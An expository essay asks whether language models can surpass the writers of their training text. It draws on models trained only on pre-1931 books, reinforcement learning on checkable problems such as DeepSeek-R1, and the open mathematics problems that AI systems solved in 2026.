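Levine thinks that such a model has copied the products of human learning without acquiring people's ability to learn from experience, which robots will need. It is hard to dispute that the model has copied these products. It is less certain that it lacks the ability to learn, because a model that has picked up some of people's reasoning from their writing could apply it to something new. The best way to study whether models go beyond their authors in this way is to control what they have read.

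Levine's explanation also differs from Rothschild's, although both start from the fact that training on text has worked better than training on video. Rothschild thinks sentences are useful because they leave out so much, which makes reasoning easier, while Levine thinks they are useful because somebody has already done the reasoning. Training a model only on plain captions, written automatically for millions of hours of video and containing no explanations, arguments or plans, could help distinguish the two. The captions would still be compact, and their vocabulary would still come from people, but they would contain very little human reasoning. The result would support Rothschild's account if the model learned to reason broadly, and Levine's if it learned little more than a model trained on the video itself.

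## Language models trained only on old books

A model that learns from people's writing how they divide the spectrum could be something like a very good library. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) takes roughly this view. Henry Farrell, whose review of Weatherby's book came up earlier, wrote it with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote the essay about the Sumerian scribe a year later. The paper argues that large models give people access to what others have recorded, as writing, print and Internet search do, and that it is a mistake to see them as minds in the making. It also compares them to markets, where a price condenses a great deal of information about wheat harvests and shipping into one number that a baker can use. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing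 indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also caution that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when it reaches one.

All this fits the social view of intelligence quite well, since both place much of human ability in the shared record. The disagreement is about what a machine can get out of that record. Farrell and colleagues argue that people and animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and choose new goals, while cultural technologies only pass on the results. They add that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They don't expect more data and computing power to change this, although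 they accept that another kind of artificial system might one day innovate.

Ordinary chatbots are a poor test of this claim, because their training text already contains most of what anyone could ask them to discover. The AI systems that produced new mathematics in 2026 are an obvious challenge to the claim, but they had learned from more than text. A cleaner test is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it for something that people worked out later.

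### A model that stops in 1930

The largest such model whose makers have described its training is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on everything up to that date.

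The team also built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on text from today's web. The twin did better on average, though removing test questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored similarly on understanding language and handling numbers, and talkie was furthest behind on knowledge. So English prose from before 1931 seems to be enough for a model to learn the basic skills, without anything peculiar to the web, such as forum posts or exam-preparation sites.

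In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with other models. One was their own TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The tests included an easier and a harder set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on each.

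| Model (before any tuning as a chatbot) | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier science (%) | Harder science (%) | Everyday scenes (%) | Scenes in old-fashioned prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
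| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

The last column comes from a check on the test itself. Luo and colleagues first removed scenes that needed modern knowledge, which made little difference. They then had a modern model rewrite some of the remaining scenes in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The modern models scored lower on the rewritten scenes, while most of the old ones scored higher. The gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model that had scored higher, shrank from 16 points to less than 2. The rewriting may have changed the difficulty in other ways, but unfamiliarity with modern English probably explains a good part of talkie's apparent weakness in common sense.

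Its weakness in science is harder to explain away, because much school science was in print by 1930 and talkie ought to have been able to learn it. Qwen3-4B did far better with less than a third as many parameters.

### Python in the prompt

Nobody in 1930 had written a computer program in the modern sense, so programming can test whether a model can learn something that the people who wrote its training text never knew. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and several smaller models of its kind a standard set of problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

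The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, which were trained on plenty of code. The old-text models improved slowly as they got larger, but every correct answer they gave was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The best answer involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, wrapping around after z, so that "hello" becomes "mjqqt". Given the function that encodes a message, talkie had to write the one that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which is correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

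That may be so, but 100 attempts is a generous allowance. A model that gets a problem right on only 3 per cent of its attempts will succeed at least once in 100 about 95 per cent of the time. Swapping a plus for a minus is also one of the more likely random changes. The result is still hard to explain if a model is like a library, because no book from 1930 contains the answer. However, the answer is only a very small step beyond the corpus.

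### Measuring surprise

Levine and colleagues also tested how well talkie could anticipate the future. They calculated how improbable each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* was according to the model. They measured this in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character and each extra bit means that the model gave the text half the probability. The figure rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

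Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoff dates of three historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to events from all periods. The measure is therefore a reasonable check that a model's knowledge stops where its makers intended. It is less useful as a test of forecasting, because both unexpected events and unfamiliar words raise the score. A report of a satellite launch would score as more surprising than a report of an election in the same year, simply because the satellite's name is not in the model's training data.

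### Later text in old books

These experiments depend on keeping out everything written after the cutoff, which is difficult. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or an old novel may come with a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such anachronisms, but a smaller, earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The released version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

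Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their filter's use of library catalogue dates. For a journal, that date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be treated as Victorian.

To estimate how much had leaked, they asked the historical models about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and a correct account for 34.5 per cent of events up to 1930 and for none of the 1,025 later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. The leakage looks small, but the test would miss most of it, because the model answered correctly for only about a third of the events up to 1930.

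Scanning errors do more damage. All the old text came from paper, and the software that turns page images into text makes mistakes on stained pages and odd layouts. One scanned passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* contained "Emerald Cit4" among strings of stray symbols. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained, with the same computation, on text that people had transcribed by hand. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer software reads the pages better but tends to insert made-up modern facts.

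The last problem is the training that turns a base model into one that can hold a conversation. The team first trained talkie for this on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. But they then had Claude, a modern model from Anthropic, judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations between the two. The average mark Claude gave talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An early version trained this way wrote in lists of tips, like a modern website.

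This makes it hard to interpret some of talkie's success. By the stricter standard, the base model recalled only 2.9 per cent of the events up to 1930, compared with 34.5 per cent for the chat version. Perhaps the base model had learned the answers but hadn't been trained to give them. Some of the gain could also have come from Claude. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning their model on answers made up almost entirely of words from a particular old document. The tuned model recalled about 6 per cent.

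Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), in the summer of 2026, but seem not to have done so by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Relativity from the books of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Researchers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis proposed this as a test of general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*.

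The nearest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained GPT-1900, the smallest of the three historical models in the table above, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts from the same period. He also used reinforcement learning to get it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain (model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). His standard base model was trained on some later text, so he made a separate version without that text (model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*).

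One of the experiments is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each one depends on the light's colour. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should also give each electron more energy. Einstein explained the result in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets, with more energy in a packet of blue light than in one of red.

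By Zhang's account, GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics. Even the good answer is weak evidence. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries before Einstein, so the idea was in the old books. Luo and colleagues also report that some of GPT-1900's tuning used answers written freely by modern models, which know about packets of light.

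Hla also gave GPT-1900 the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity, but the model mostly couldn't make use of it. A woman in a windowless lift feels her feet press on the floor but can't tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or speeding up through empty space. If it is speeding up, a beam of light that enters at one side will strike the far wall slightly lower, because the lift has moved while the light was crossing. If the two situations are equivalent, gravity must bend light too.

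### Zahavy's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is more basic than size. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction is applying a known rule to a case, such as using Newton's law to work out where Mars will be next month, induction is finding a rule that fits many observations, and abduction is proposing a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

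His evidence is the history of general relativity. Induction needs data that the current theory fails to fit, and in 1907 there was hardly any. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known discrepancy was that Mercury's orbit drifted 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicted, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have found almost no error to reduce. Einstein also could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because he deduced everything else from them.

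Zahavy concludes that Einstein could make his leap because he imagined physical situations such as falling. He thinks a machine would need a simulated physical world to do the same, but that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. Much of the work between 1912 and 1915 was a laborious search for equations that satisfied those assumptions. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations early on but rejected them by mistake, which delayed the theory by two years. Zahavy suggests that a machine could find such a mistake by dropping the assumptions one at a time.

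The point about prediction error is strong if the learner sees only measurements of planets. But a language model predicts what people write, and by 1911 physicists were writing about a serious conflict. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a model could notice this contradiction in the literature, much as it might find a bug in a program, but thinks that choosing the right repair is a different problem. But old scientific books contain many repairs, good and bad, along with the reasons people gave for them. Vulcan was one of the bad ones, and astronomers arrived at it by abduction. A model trained on these books could learn something about how people propose explanations, and Zahavy doesn't show that it couldn't.

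Hla's experiment also fits the theory badly. He supplied the surprising observations and even the lift, so he did part of the leap for the model, and it still failed. That suggests a more ordinary weakness, which also appears in the table above, where GPT-1900 scored no better than guessing on the harder school science questions.

### Good predictions from a wrong law

Better evidence for a limit comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025), a study by Sendhil Mullainathan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it became very accurate. To test whether it had learned the law behind the paths, they gave it a little information about the forces on the planets and looked at how it filled in the rest.

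Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a planet twice as far from its star is pulled a quarter as strongly. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described the model's answers, and the formula was nonsense. According to Zhang, the model also produced a different wrong law for each solar system.

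In an hour, the Earth travels about 107,000 kilometres along its orbit, and the Sun's gravity pulls it only about 38 kilometres away from a straight line. Someone could predict the Earth's next position almost correctly by continuing that line, without knowing that gravity exists. Earlier positions show how the path curves, so copying the curve removes most of the remaining error. The law of gravity is needed only for a new situation, such as a star with a different mass.

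Lupyan and colleagues argue that a powerful enough learner, trained to predict, will end up with a model of the world. Here training produced successful prediction but no model of the world, even with 20 billion tokens of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which discusses the same puzzle, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about models trained on text. The transformer saw only coordinates, so it had to discover the law of gravity itself, which people had not done until Newton. A model trained on old books would find the law in them, along with two centuries of explanation and worked examples. Sergey Levine argues that text is so useful because its authors have already done the thinking, which would predict this difference. But his argument is also a reason for caution about the 1911 test, because nobody had yet written down the law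 that the model has to find.

### Small models or a limit of text

Most of the failures so far are probably due to small models and bad scans. The historical models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, and the scans lose much of what the books contained. Performance on most tests, including the Python test, improves with model size. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to rediscover relativity, whatever the limits of text may be.

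The 1911 test is also a poor way to find out whether models can match the people who wrote their training text. Thousands of physicists had read the same literature and almost none of them came close to general relativity, so a model that failed would have done no worse than nearly all of them. Tests of smaller steps would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from shortly after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. Researchers could also test Zahavy's theory directly by giving one copy of a large historical model Einstein's assumptions and another copy only the observations. If he is right, the first should get much further.

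If a model trained on text up to 1915 derived relativity, the result would be hard to trust, because later text might have slipped into its training data. Even if only one token in 100 million of a trillion-token corpus came from after 1915, that would still be 10,000 tokens, enough for a chapter on relativity. Larger corpora are harder to clean, so the models most likely to succeed, those trained on the most text, would also be the most likely to have seen the answer.

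Another approach is to measure how the training text affects the number of discoveries a model makes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from a statistical rule for estimating the chance of seeing something new. Suppose 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of the facts occur only once. The chance that the next document states a new fact is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to show that a model whose probabilities match the world's will make false statements at about that rate, if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

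In science, untested claims aren't equally likely to be true. A chemist can tell that some untested compounds are promising and that most are absurd, so Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If half the candidates are true, a model that proposes them will make one discovery for every false statement. If a tenth are true, it will make one discovery for every nine false ones. A model can therefore only make discoveries by going beyond its training text, which also leads it to make errors.

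The experiments varied how many facts appeared only once in the training data. Some models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and others had to propose DNA changes that would have a given effect. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff date. Models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once consistently made more discoveries, and differences in the variety of the data didn't explain this.

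The models produced correct results that weren't in their training text, which counts against the strict version of the claim that models can only transmit existing knowledge. But the researchers had fixed the form of each answer in advance, as a formula or a stretch of DNA. Einstein had to propose that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which wasn't on anyone's list of candidates. Farrell and colleagues could fairly say that they meant innovation like Einstein's.

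A model that proposes many candidate theories also needs a way to tell which are true. Farrell and colleagues say that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, and text alone may not fix this. For gravity, one check was available by 1911. Astronomers had already published the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, and in November 1915 Einstein took it as a triumph when his equations gave that figure. A model with only the old books could have tested its own theories against the same number.

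## Training on checkable problems: what it adds to what text taught

Einstein could tell that his figure for Mercury's orbit was right because astronomers had already measured it. Developers use the same kind of check to train language models after pretraining. They give the model problems whose answers a program can verify, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. In 2026, models trained on more than text solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so machines can now go beyond what the writers of their training text knew. It is much harder to tell how much of that ability came from the text.

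### Attempts, checks and small corrections

Suppose a base model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" several times. It will give different answers because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program checks only the final number in each attempt, giving a reward of 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. For programming questions, the checker runs the code on test cases.

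The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of reinforcement learning in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its method scores each answer relative to the others to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, because a large change based on a few lucky attempts could damage it.

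If all 16 attempts fail, every answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 1 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, which gives it something to learn from. A new network choosing tokens at random would practically never be right, so it would never start to improve. Reinforcement learning on questions like these therefore depends on pretraining for its first successes.

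### From 15.6 to 77.9 per cent

DeepSeek began with a base model of 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually train a model on solutions written by people before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for a version called R1-Zero, suspecting that human examples would limit what the model tried. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

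Training took 10,400 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, its score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began checking earlier steps and trying other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started to use the word "wait" much more often.

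Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to format an answer, since base models often format their responses badly when they get no examples. But a model doesn't need thousands of tokens of working to learn where to put its answer, so formatting can't be the whole explanation.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then by reinforcement learning, then on more examples that included ordinary writing, and finally by reinforcement learning again.

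### New ability, or ability the text had already taught?

DeepSeek's researchers give much of the credit to the pretraining corpus. It contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of its web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even a model that saw no human examples after pretraining may have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

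In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training adds anything that the base model lacked. They gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Many attempts can distinguish a model that rarely solves a problem from one that never does. A base model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of its tries has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

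The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves eight of a test's ten problems on 20 per cent of its tries and can't do the other two. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the ten on 90 per cent of its tries and can't do the other four. With one try per problem, the base model averages 16 per cent and the trained model 54. With 20 tries per problem, where a problem counts as solved if any try succeeds, the base model averages about 79 per cent and the trained model 60.

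Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did much better on the first try, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Longer training made the trade-off worse. In one run, first-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

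A model could get an AIME problem right by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. The researchers therefore read the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. Code almost never passes a whole set of tests by chance, so the programming results are also unlikely to be due to luck.

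By contrast, a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. New text therefore gave that model abilities that reinforcement learning had not. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the small model was learning from text that another model's practice had helped produce.

Two other studies from 2025 suggest that a little training can bring out a lot of ability. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues got strong results in competition mathematics by training a model on just 817 carefully chosen solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its score on 500 varied problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, as high as when they used about 1,200 problems.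 One problem can't teach a model the algebra and geometry needed for hundreds of others, so the model must have learned most of it earlier. However, its pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, and it might have gained less without that.

### When the training goes on for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for far longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model did better than its starting model even when both had many tries, and it solved kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the experiment is better evidence about continued training than about what a pure base model contains.

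The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from Yue and colleagues. A curriculum starts with problems that the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones. This avoids the difficulty of the 16 failed attempts, because practice on one level can raise the chance of success on the next from almost zero to a level high enough for training to use. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this idea with artificial problems, which let researchers control exactly what a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities to problems slightly harder than those it had seen, but not to much harder ones.

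The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Suppose a proof has six steps, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will succeed 53 per cent of the time. One could say that training added nothing new, because the base model could already produce every step. But the base model would almost certainly have missed the proof in 1,024 tries, so nobody could have used it to find the proof. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only for a realistic number of tries.

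The evidence from 2025 suggests that, on school and competition problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. On problems that need long chains of steps, making each step reliable may amount to a new ability. People had already solved the competition problems, so results on them can't show whether a model can surpass everyone who wrote its training text.

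### The open problems of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. Roughly, the conjecture concerns problems with many constraints for which even a poor approximate solution is extremely hard to find (*As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

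Suppose everyone at a party must choose a colour to wear, and for each pair of friends, a rule determines one's colour from the other's. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. One can pick a colour for the first guest, follow the rules from friend to friend, and start again with another colour if they clash. The unique games conjecture says that when a few rules must be broken and there are enough colours, telling a party where 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one where at most 1 per cent can may be about as hard as any puzzle with quickly checkable solutions. A proof would imply that, unless all such puzzles are easy, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximation on many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

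Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how tightly waves can concentrate, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version of that proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

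djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four.

Generating huge numbers of candidates until one passes a check probably doesn't explain most of the machines' success. That method would suit counterexamples, since a single case can disprove a general claim. But among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, got a similar figure for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples. Most of the others were general arguments, which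 are much harder to find by chance.

### What the models took from the literature

Some of the tools clearly came from published papers. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the trick was already published, nobody had thought of using it on these problems, and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

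Another October result proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. This was a step towards the proof announced in November. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. People were also close to some of the other results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that many colleagues had been getting close to answering one of the great questions about simple quantum circuits. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone on unique games when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof.

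Other results depart further from the literature. Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture and is married to Aaronson, found that the model's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code". A code in this sense is a way of writing out a solution with so much repetition that a few spot checks will expose a mistake. Researchers already had several well-known codes, but the model used none of them. A new method for multiplying tables of numbers also differs completely from the methods people had been refining. And in 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether every quantum operation can run efficiently with the help of a suitable device that answers yes-or-no questions. The model proved that the answer is yes, although most experts expected no, and a program that merely reproduced the balance of opinion in its training text would have answered no too.

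These cases seriously weaken Farrell and colleagues' claim that large models only pass on what people have recorded. They fit better with the idea of a collective brain, in which most inventions recombine what different people already know. A model that has read nearly all published mathematics can connect papers whose authors would never have met. The new code for unique games may go beyond recombination, though mathematicians had only begun to understand the proof when Moshkovitz described it.

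### What search and checking supplied

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this means 1 to 20 million tokens. A long novel is about 200,000 tokens, so the model may have written the equivalent of 5 to 100 long novels to settle one question. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof of the month before took thousands of agents.

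The model attempted about 4,000 major problems and produced results on 372 (roughly 9 per cent). OpenAI counted only 63 per cent of those results as complete solutions. If the model had been unable to tell good proofs from bad ones, someone would have had to find the good ones among thousands of plausible failures.

Lean helps with this, and 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results and repaired 14 others. The Riemann proof practically requires a Lean check, because reading its Lean version at 1,000 lines an hour would take 17,400 hours, more than eight years of full-time work.

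A checker also depends on human writing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. The statement of the result about the zeta function's zeros is only nine lines long and uses the definition in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics built by volunteers over years. Many of the questions used in reinforcement learning come from textbooks and competitions. So even the part of a model's training that least resembles reading relies on lasting structures that a community has made.

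Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each ingredient contributed, because the company hasn't published how it trained the model. It released its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems. It would help if OpenAI ran a version of the test by Yue and colleagues, giving the base model behind the October results the same 4,000 problems and the same computing time to see how many it solved.

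### Text or experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expect the next AI systems to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they credit human data with giving language models remarkable generality. But in fields such as mathematics and programming, they write, what AI can learn from people's data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

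Silver has since taken the idea further. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a machine existing human knowledge avoids the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains without pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

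Go is the best precedent. In 2017 Silver and colleagues showed that a program could learn to beat every earlier version by playing only against itself. But even when two Go players move at random, one of them wins, so the program gets useful feedback from its first game. Random tokens will almost never answer a mathematics question. A system that starts without text would need a long series of easier tasks leading up to the hard ones, and would have to rediscover notation and ideas that took people centuries to develop.

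On the other view, pretraining supplies most of the ability and reinforcement learning mainly makes it usable. The results from the single training problem and the 817 solutions support this, as do the models trained on old books. GPT-1900 was trained with reinforcement learning on physics problems, but it was a small model with a poor corpus and made almost no progress.

The mathematics of 2026 partly supports each view. Sauer's trick had been in print for years, so published mathematics was far from exhausted, contrary to what Silver and Sutton suggested. But a base model that only continued text would have been unlikely to spend three hours trying and rejecting approaches. Practice on checkable problems is the most likely source of that habit, since R1-Zero developed it without examples.

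### Fields without a checker

No program can check a historical argument the way Lean checks a proof, or verify that an essay is good. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from real-world results. An AI system could learn from the heart rate and sleep of someone who wants to get fit, or from the exam results of someone learning Spanish. On this view, medicine and teaching should eventually advance as mathematics has, though more slowly, because a patient may take months to recover while a proof checker takes minutes. The approach offers less for questions that never produce a result, such as what caused the First World War.

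If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, it should do about as well in these fields as the best writing in its training data, across more subjects than any one author covers. Further gains would come from better text, and training on mathematics would help only where general habits, such as rechecking a claim, carry over.

DeepSeek measured R1 at each stage of its training. The last row of the table shows the percentage of open-ended requests on which a language-model judge preferred R1's answer to a rival's.

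| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | After more examples, including writing | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Open-ended requests (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

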